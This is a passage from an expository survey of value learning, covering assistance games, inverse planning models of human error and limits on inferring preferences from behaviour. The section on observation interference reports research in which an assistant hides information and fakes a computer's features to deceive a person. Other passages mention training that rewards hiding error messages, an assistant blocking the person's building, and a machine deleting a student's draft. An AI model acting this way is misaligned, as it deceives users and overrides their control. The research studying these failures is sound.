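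An expert who ignores the robot makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two paperclips can conclude only that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips. This is a poor result for someone with θ = 0.51, who barely prefers paperclips:

| Person makes | Value of person's items | Robot's average estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value of robot's items | Total |
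|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two paperclips | 1.02 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on their own items, the person gains 4.1 from the robot's.

The same calculation works for any θ. Making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), and making one of each always leads to 51. One of each is therefore best when

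$$51 \ge 92\,\theta \quad\text{and}\quad 51 \ge 92\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \tfrac{41}{92} \le \theta \le \tfrac{51}{92}$$

or between about 0.446 and 0.554. If the robot realises that the person is teaching in this way, its estimate after seeing two paperclips rises from 0.75 to about 0.78, but it still makes 90 paperclips. Neither player can then gain by changing policy.

This proves that expert demonstrations are not always best, even for a robot that assumes it is watching an expert. But averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it helps only people who are nearly indifferent.

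Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid. A simulated person steered a robot for half the available time, and then the robot started from a random square and acted alone, using a reward it had inferred by maximum-entropy IRL. The expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The instructive demonstration was the path τ with the highest value of

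$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) \;-\; \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalizes departures from φ_θ, the feature totals the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η sets the size of the penalty. In the paper's illustration, this path visited both areas of high reward, and the robot inferred a much better map of the rewards.

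Across 500 random reward functions with 3 or 10 features, robots that saw instructive demonstrations lost less reward and inferred rewards closer to the true ones. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person was somewhat random. A robot that assumed the person acted purely at random learned nothing from the path, and one that assumed perfect choices could not distinguish between the many rewards that share a best path. The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot used, which a real person usually would not know.

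### Planning for both players

The calculation is still very large after the reduction to one decision-maker, because the coordinator has to choose a rule that specifies the person's action for every possible θ. Suppose a person and a robot are cooking with two ingredients, and at each step each of them can prepare either ingredient or do nothing. If θ is one of two possible recipes, there are 3² = 9 rules for the person's next move. With six recipes there are 3⁶ = 729, and the coordinator must consider each one together with each of the robot's actions, at every step.

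Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the rules. A robot's plan σ consists of an action aᴿ now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each thing the person might do. Anyone evaluating σ therefore already knows how the robot will respond to each of the person's actions, and can work out the person's best action directly. If s includes θ, the value of the plan is

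$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

where T gives the transition probabilities. This is value iteration with the person's choice inside it, and it finds the same optimal policy. Replacing the maximum with a weighted average gives a version for people who choose imperfectly, as long as their choices depend on the values of their options.

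With three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 for the old one. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. But these are still tiny problems, and adding a third ingredient increased the new method's time to five seconds.

Solutions to assistance games show how a robot can be useful before it knows what the person wants. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or soup, and the robot begins by preparing meat, which both recipes need. In conventional reward learning, a machine first infers the reward and then acts on it. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that an assistant that does both together can satisfy people's preferences better.

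In the same game, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, which only the soup needs, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing wastes time, but the robot can infer from it that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. Preparing an ingredient that both recipes need might confuse the robot. Pairs that played this way always made the right dish, whereas pairs in which the person acted as an ordinary expert and the robot used IRL failed up to half the time.

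### When the person may not be teaching

Doing nothing means "sandwich" only if both players understand it that way. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) bases its version of the game on a cognitive science model of how people teach. The simulated person is "pedagogic", choosing actions partly for their effect on the robot's belief, with some Boltzmann randomness. The robot is "pragmatic", interpreting each action as a teacher's choice. In a kitchen with four recipes and a fairly reliable person (β = 5), the pair made the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for standard IRL. With a very erratic person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

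Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a game can have several such understandings. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing the button that matches the object's colour is the natural convention, but the reverse works equally well if both players expect it. A robot that has practised only with a simulated partner could learn a convention that real people don't use.

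A robot that expects teaching can also read too much into ordinary behaviour. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. Someone who doesn't mind the grass and isn't teaching is equally likely to cross it or take the pavement. A teacher who doesn't mind would always cross it, to show that this is allowed. So if a person takes the pavement, a robot that expects a teacher concludes that the grass is forbidden. A "literal" robot, which expects no teaching and starts with even odds, raises the probability that the grass is forbidden only to two thirds.

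Milli and Dragan proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Let V be the payoff, labelled with one letter for the person and then one for the robot (P for pedagogic, L for literal). Then

$$V_{PP} \ge V_{PL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LP}$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a person who teaches the literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't.

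They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people. The literal robot was slightly better at identifying the reward even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this was because people vary in how much they teach. The results were no different when the robot could estimate how much each person taught.

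*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* defends pragmatic robots by arguing that they give people more control. A person and a robot each have one block left to place. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives this less than a one-third chance. If the robot uses IRL, a block at the side doesn't change its estimate, because that block fits both shapes, and a block on top suggests the wrong shape, so the person can't get the shape they want. A pragmatic robot takes "side" to mean the first shape and "top" to mean the second, so the person can get either one without wasting a move. For games like this, where people can signal what they want without losing reward, the paper proves that one round of such reasoning finds an optimal solution, and its algorithm finds it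 quickly.

This is a good argument about what people could do, but it doesn't remove the risk that Milli and Dragan identified. Someone who wants the second shape and happens to start at the side will get the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot. They can learn the convention from that mistake, but learning this way is acceptable with toy blocks and not where a single mistake does serious harm.

### Building houses in Minecraft

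Earlier researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

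PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that with this reward the setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

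Their own method separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts, from everything that has happened so far, which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. With a simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's block changes from 200 to 158.

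The simulated person needed as much care as the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with them:

| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of house built alone in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% |
| Copies recorded actions | 1.89 | 17% |
| Copies recorded actions, with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
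| Real people | – | 42% |

The reward-maximising model was far better at building than real people, while the model that only copied people accumulated small errors. The model that combined copying with planning behaved most like real people overall and generally produced the best assistants.

Real players rated the resulting assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed that the first assistant learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

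This is the strongest evidence so far that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but the experiment relied on two things that are missing when the goal is a person's values. The assistant could learn which goals were likely from a collection of houses, and each player knew exactly what they wanted because the researchers showed them a blueprint. People often have to find out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning their own preferences, like a gambler trying unfamiliar slot machines.

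The trained Minecraft assistant also performed just as well with search switched off. Its neural network then chose moves without explicitly comparing what they would achieve under different goals. Theorems about optimal assistants apply to such a network only to the extent that training has made its play close to optimal, which is hard to check in situations that did not occur in training.

### Asking or acting

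Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions and a language model playing the person. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to existing language models without further training. When a request is ambiguous, its program, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth the user's time.

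In simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct its answers, it often inferred that asking first had no advantage. General-purpose reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification the more effort they put into reasoning. But the users in these tests were language models, which may be more patient and consistent than people.

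### What the helper lets the person see

In the original game, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) and asked whether an assistant that shares a person's goals would ever hide things from that person.

Sometimes it does the opposite. Suppose an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, they should not run it, and they get 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, they can run the experiment only when the software works, and they get 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures. Earlier research found that training on human feedback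 can reward a system for hiding error messages.

In other cases the best assistant does hide information. For example, it may know which versions of a program are compatible with a person's other software but have no way to tell the person. Its best policy is then to remove the incompatible versions from the list the person sees. If the person knows this policy, they learn more from the shorter list than they would from the full one.

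In a more troubling example, a person chooses between two computers that both have ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it had graphics chips, so that the person's choice reveals whether they prefer graphics chips or ordinary processors. It later uses this knowledge to choose on their behalf. The person benefits overall, but most people would call this deception. In theory, the assistant needs neither trick if the assistant and the person can exchange messages freely. Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to remain in practice, because messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

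The assistant may also hide information because the person makes mistakes. Suppose one of two options is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can provide a full manual, which shows which option is better and by how much, or a summary, which shows only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who reads the manual picks the better option 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of 3.86. If they read only the summary, they expect the better option to be worth 4 and pick it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93, so the assistant withholds the manual.

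This result depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Someone who followed the manual's advice would do equally well with either document. An assistant with the wrong model of human error could therefore keep people uninformed for no benefit.

### Learning to work together

The theory of optimal pairs assumes that the two players have agreed on their policies in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who must learn to cooperate over many rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both see the reward. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions per player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies.

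Their algorithms are the first proven to learn such games efficiently. Over time, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The players learn faster if they start with a shared code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant.

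In this model, the person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that learning is fundamentally limited without this restriction, so their guarantee does not cover an assistant that influences what people want. The person also has to follow an algorithm that calculates a good joint plan and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Few people will do this, so a practical assistant still has to model how people choose, including their mistakes.

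## Modelling human error with inverse planning from cognitive science

People constantly infer what others want from their actions, and they allow for mistakes. If a friend walks to a café, finds it closed and walks back, we infer that the friend wanted to go to the café and didn't know it was closed. In the 2000s, cognitive scientists began to model this ability with much the same mathematics as IRL. They called it inverse planning, because the observer assumes that a person's actions follow a plan and works backwards from them to the person's goals and beliefs. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) set out an early version in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, and they tested it in detail four years later.

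### Guessing where an alien is going

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. The researchers built a model of a planner for each explanation. The first has a single fixed goal, so any odd move is noise. The second can change its goal along the way, and the third can visit a subgoal first. All three are Boltzmann-rational and incur a small penalty for each step until they reach the goal. The observer then works out the probability of each goal as in Bayesian IRL, but with a short list of places instead of all possible rewards. For comparison, the researchers added a rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards.

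In the first experiment, 16 people watched dots, which the researchers called aliens, move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by one alien and predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

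| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb nearly matched the best model in the first experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. It did worse when the wall had a gap and the alien walked around the wall anyway, because the rule doesn't account for routes the alien could have taken but didn't. In those cases, people doubted that the alien was heading for a goal just beyond the gap, since it would have gone through the gap to get there.

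Baker and colleagues were modelling the observer, so these correlations measure agreement with the people watching. The aliens had no real goals to check against. Baker and colleagues wrote that human action may be irrational in many situations, and that our mental models may be simpler than the world they describe. A program could therefore match human observers perfectly and still be wrong about what the person being watched wants.

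### A stop at the doughnut shop

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, used inverse planning to model how people judge whether one character is helping or hindering another. Two of the co-authors, Owain Evans and Noah Goodman, later applied the method to value learning with Andreas Stuhlmüller. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), the three wanted to infer the preferences of the person being watched. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking accurately and still get that person's values wrong.

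In their main example, Alice sets off for lunch along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was slightly closer to where she started.

A preference for doughnuts doesn't explain Alice's path, because she should then have gone to the nearer branch. Random error can explain her path, as it can any other, but not why she went wrong at a doughnut shop rather than somewhere else. It also leads to vague predictions about her next lunch.

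The third explanation is that Alice discounts time inconsistently. With an ordinary discount factor, waiting one more step always reduces a reward by the same proportion, so the passage of time alone never reverses a preference. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward U that is d steps away is worth

$$\frac{U}{1 + kd}$$

where k sets how impatient the person is. Someone like this might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

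Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to Alice, and a meal at the café is worth 10. The café is 11 steps away if she passes the second doughnut shop and 13 if she avoids it.

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 8 | 0.67 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 9 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Café, short route | 11 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
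| Café, long route | 13 | 0.71 | – |

At the start, the café by the short route looks best to Alice, so she sets off that way. When she is one step from the second shop, she values the doughnut more than the café, and she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her a naive agent because she wrongly expects her later self to share her present priorities. Beth, a sophisticated agent, has the same preferences but knows that she would give in on the short route. She would end up with a doughnut worth 0.60 to her, so she takes the long route to the café, worth 0.71.

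An observer who knows that Alice is naive can infer from her lapse that the café's utility U is between 8 and 12. At the start she chose the café over the nearer doughnut shop, so U/12 > 6/9, and U must be above 8. Later she gave in to the doughnuts, so U/4 < 6/2, and U must be below 12. An observer who assumes that she plans consistently might conclude from the same lunch that she likes doughnuts better.

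In practice, the observer doesn't know what kind of agent Alice is. Evans and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian program to jointly infer her utilities, her beliefs, her impatience k, how random her choices are, and whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated. From Alice's path alone, they infer that she is either naive or very erratic.

False beliefs add further possible explanations. Beth's long route passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have taken that route to avoid temptation, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. These explanations imply different preferences, and observing one walk isn't enough to tell which is right.

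### Checking against human judgement

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two trips that suggested a preference for the café, and were told that the agent knew about all the restaurants. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people saw one path without that background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and ordinary preferences then ranked above time inconsistency, and the three leading explanations for each path were the same for the program and the people.

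In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the people thought it did. A model that assumes the agent is time-consistent infers a preference for doughnuts. This is evidence that people don't just count choices, but the margin of error on the 54% was seven points, so they may have been evenly split.

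The comparison also uses onlookers' judgements as the standard for whether someone's preferences have been inferred correctly. That is reasonable for choices about lunch, where most people have been tempted themselves, but onlookers can share a mistake. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for further work.

### Plans that fail

Hyperbolic discounting describes someone whose priorities change, but people with steady priorities also fail to reach their goals because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models a person who plans a few steps ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then plans again. The amount of planning varies at random, and the person sometimes pursues a poor option while searching for a plan.

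In their maze, an agent needs keys to open doors and reach one of three coloured gems, and each key works once. In one example, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem and gets stuck. The program still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a planner that looks only a few steps ahead would do this.

Boltzmann-rational models place randomness in each action rather than in the planning. They therefore assign a fair amount of probability to people undoing their last few steps, so they learn too little when someone turns back to fetch a forgotten key. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a pilot study with eight people and ten paths. Their new program's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL, even though they gave the Bayesian IRL program the paths in advance.

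They also tested their program on paths from five real people, this time scoring it on whether it found the right goal. Three quarters of the way through a path, it was right 73% to 79% of the time in two tasks. One task had only three possible goals and the other only five, while a program that assists people in daily life would not have such a short list to choose from.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

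Alice's lapse put an upper limit on how much she values the café. A consistent planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would walk to the café whether it was worth 9 or 900, so the observer would never learn which. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is common. They began with the equation that value iteration uses for a rational agent:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big]$$

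Changing each part of it produces a different kind of error. Softening the maximum produces random mistakes. Altering the probabilities P produces optimism, pessimism or an exaggerated sense of control. Distorting r can make losses count for more than gains, and changing how the agent discounts the future produces short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting.

In small random tasks, every error tested except distorted rewards had some setting at which behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did, if the observer knew the error exactly. A driving simulation shows why. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars whichever of four possible rewards they had, so the observer learned almost nothing. The most short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Their behaviour cut the observer's uncertainty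 by about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. Treating a systematically biased person as if they made random errors could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. For example, an observer who knew that a person was short-sighted but had the wrong formula for it still did better than one who assumed random errors. Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people, because nobody can assign a real person a known bias and a known reward.

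### Learning the errors from data

Cognitive science gave value learning explicit models of particular errors, such as giving in to temptation or not knowing that a shop is closed, but not a complete list of errors. Assuming the wrong error can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A machine that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

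Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, the mapping from a person's reward to their behaviour. The planner can't be learned from data alone, because any reward can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. They therefore assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions.

One version assumes access to the person's rewards in some tasks. A neural network learns from 7,000 such tasks how the person turns rewards into actions. The machine then keeps the network unchanged and, for 1,000 new tasks, adjusts the rewards until the network's predictions match what the person did. The other version assumes only that the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, and the machine then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

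The researchers tested both on 12 simulated demonstrators in small grids. The first six were each of a different type: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were of the same types but also made random errors. The table gives the average percentage of the maximum reward that a machine earned by planning with what it had inferred.

| Model of the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors | All 12 |
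|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned by starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the planner was the safest choice for someone who didn't know what kind of demonstrator to expect. But when demonstrators made only systematic errors, it did no better on average than assuming they were optimal. An exact planner with the same wrong assumption did better than both, because the network only approximates planning. Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from this approximation outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for demonstrators who were both time-inconsistent and erratic, where learning from known rewards earned 98% to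 99% and assuming Boltzmann rationality earned at most 77%.

That version also needs thousands of tasks in which somebody already knows what the person wants. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Adding language models

Recent work uses language models to suggest explanations of behaviour that no programmer has written down. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model propose 20 hypotheses about a person's tastes and estimate how likely each action would be under each one. They then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how probable each hypothesis is, given the person's actions.

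In one test, a person walks towards a Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, and turns back to eat at a Chinese one. The combined method gave a 48.4% probability to the correct ranking, with Japanese food first and Chinese second. The same language model, GPT-4o, gave that ranking 1.2% when asked directly. In a more open-ended test, a simulated office worker ate something other than her favourite foods on three days out of four, for reasons such as illness. The combined method gave a 37% probability to her true tastes, Thai and Indian food, compared with 5% for the language model alone, which mostly inferred that she liked plain food. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may gain less from the combined method.

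Other systems have the language model do more of the modelling. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes a model of the person to suit each question and revises it if the answer remains uncertain. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the idea to a person and a robot building something together. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible target and compares each prediction with what they did, so the robot needn't compute an optimal plan for every target.

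Writing models more flexibly doesn't guarantee a better account of human error. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) has a language model write a new model of the person for each situation, but every model is still Boltzmann-rational. Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may also propose stereotyped explanations. If the true explanation isn't among those proposed, more observation doesn't help, just as it didn't with the commuter who wrongly believed that the fast road was jammed. Chan and colleagues note that people have a mixture of irrationalities, some of which nobody has discovered yet.

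## Whether behaviour alone can separate preferences from mistakes

Even perfect predictions of what people do would not show which of their actions are mistakes. Christiano argued this with what he called the easy goal inference problem. In it, a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought even this easy version was "wide open".

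A machine can match a person by using the table of the person's behaviour directly, but to do better it needs a model of the person's errors to determine which behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore called the error model "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning doesn't supply one because it selects for accurate predictions, and a model that treats a habit as a mistake may predict exactly the same actions as one that treats it as a preference.

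Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. IRL's successes in route planning fall within this exception. He did not expect the exception to cover designing a city or running a company.

### Three explanations for eating cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned a similar argument into a theorem, which they published at a machine learning conference in 2018. They represent a person as a planner applied to a reward function. The planner, p, includes everything that turns wants into actions, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A machine observes only the resulting policy, π. A planner and a reward R are a possible explanation of the person if

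$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy, which proves the theorem. As in Ng and Russell's analysis, the whole policy is assumed to be known, so more observation would not help.

Suppose a woman can eat a slice of cake or decline it, and she eats it. At least three explanations fit:

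| Planner | Reward for eating | Reward for declining | How a machine should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | 0 | Bring more cake |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 0 | Hide the cake |
| Always eats, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either way, she doesn't care |

Observing a woman in different circumstances does not show whether she buys cake because she loves it or because she acts against her own preferences. Suppose she buys cake at $5 but not at $6. She may love cake and value it at between $5 and $6, or she may hate cake, enjoy losing money, and always do what she likes least. Both explanations predict the same purchases at every price. By contrast, an observer can resolve much of the ambiguity about an optimal agent's preferences by watching it in enough environments.

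Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The same gap appears in Bayesian IRL. To calculate how probable a policy is under some reward, an observer has to average over planners,

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and watching the person doesn't supply the prior P(p). Ramachandran and Amir filled the gap by assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner.

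A machine that assumes nothing about the planner can't guarantee a small loss. Suppose serving cake and withholding it can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the woman. The worst mistake then loses 2. Always serving cake risks that full loss, while tossing a coin risks an average loss of 1, and no rule can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general result from earlier work on corrupted reward signals: whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss.

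### Why simple explanations don't help

Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems, and researchers usually get around them with Occam's razor, a preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor does not remove the self-defeating cake-hater, even though this seems like the kind of explanation it should remove.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that explains a policy also contains that policy, because the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" recovers it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy. But some absurd explanations are barely longer than the policy:

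- a planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most immediately, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least immediately, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else

If K is the length of the shortest program, each of these satisfies

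$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

for every pair (p, R) that fits, where c is a small constant. A reward of 1 for whatever the person does is the same kind of reward that, in the two-state task, paid the agent for pressing particular buttons. A machine that adopts it treats every action, including every slip, as exactly what the person wanted.

Reversing an explanation also adds little complexity. If −p is the planner that does with R what p does with −R, then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the program needs little more than two extra minus signs. Even if a machine somehow found the right explanation, it would have almost no reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer it to one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

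Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward can fit any policy. They also proved their results about complexity, but only for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, add at most c to a program's length. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the single character "0" and every alternative is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one. This gap is real but small in practice, because a language that favoured the right explanation in this way would have the answer built into it.

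Their last claim is the conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much longer than the absurd ones. Proving this would require a formal definition of that explanation, which would already solve the problem, so they argue from examples. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some people changed their minds about a puzzle after hearing an argument.

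How badly Occam's razor fails depends on whether the conjecture is true. In the usual version of the razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability. If the reasonable explanation is 100 bits longer than an absurd one, the razor all but rules out the reasonable one. If the conjecture is false and the two are about the same length, the razor just doesn't favour either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the absurd pairs about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the three pairs listed above but allows mixtures of them.

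### Mistaken models of people

Working IRL algorithms avoid the theorem by assuming a planner, so they depend on that planner being accurate enough. Steinhardt and Evans describe how a machine can be wrong about a person's available actions, information, or long-term plans. For example, it might infer that someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it enjoys resetting passwords.

In one example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. After six days, a model that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the model attributes her choices mostly to noise, and that probability returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

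A model can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the person's preferences. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which they simply enjoy boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may be less accurate, so a machine that selects for accuracy would choose the wrong model. The error becomes apparent only when a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it.

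Checking a theory of someone's preferences against their choices in hypothetical situations would still miss some errors. Steinhardt and Evans extend Evans's earlier example of a smoker to Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his choices across a wide range of such situations, but most people who know about addiction would reject it.

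Records can mislead in the same way if they leave out what the person saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in settings such as healthcare, where a clinician may respond to something that nobody wrote down. Its method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. A small change suggests that information is missing, but it does not rule out a mistake by the expert.

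### How wrong a model can be

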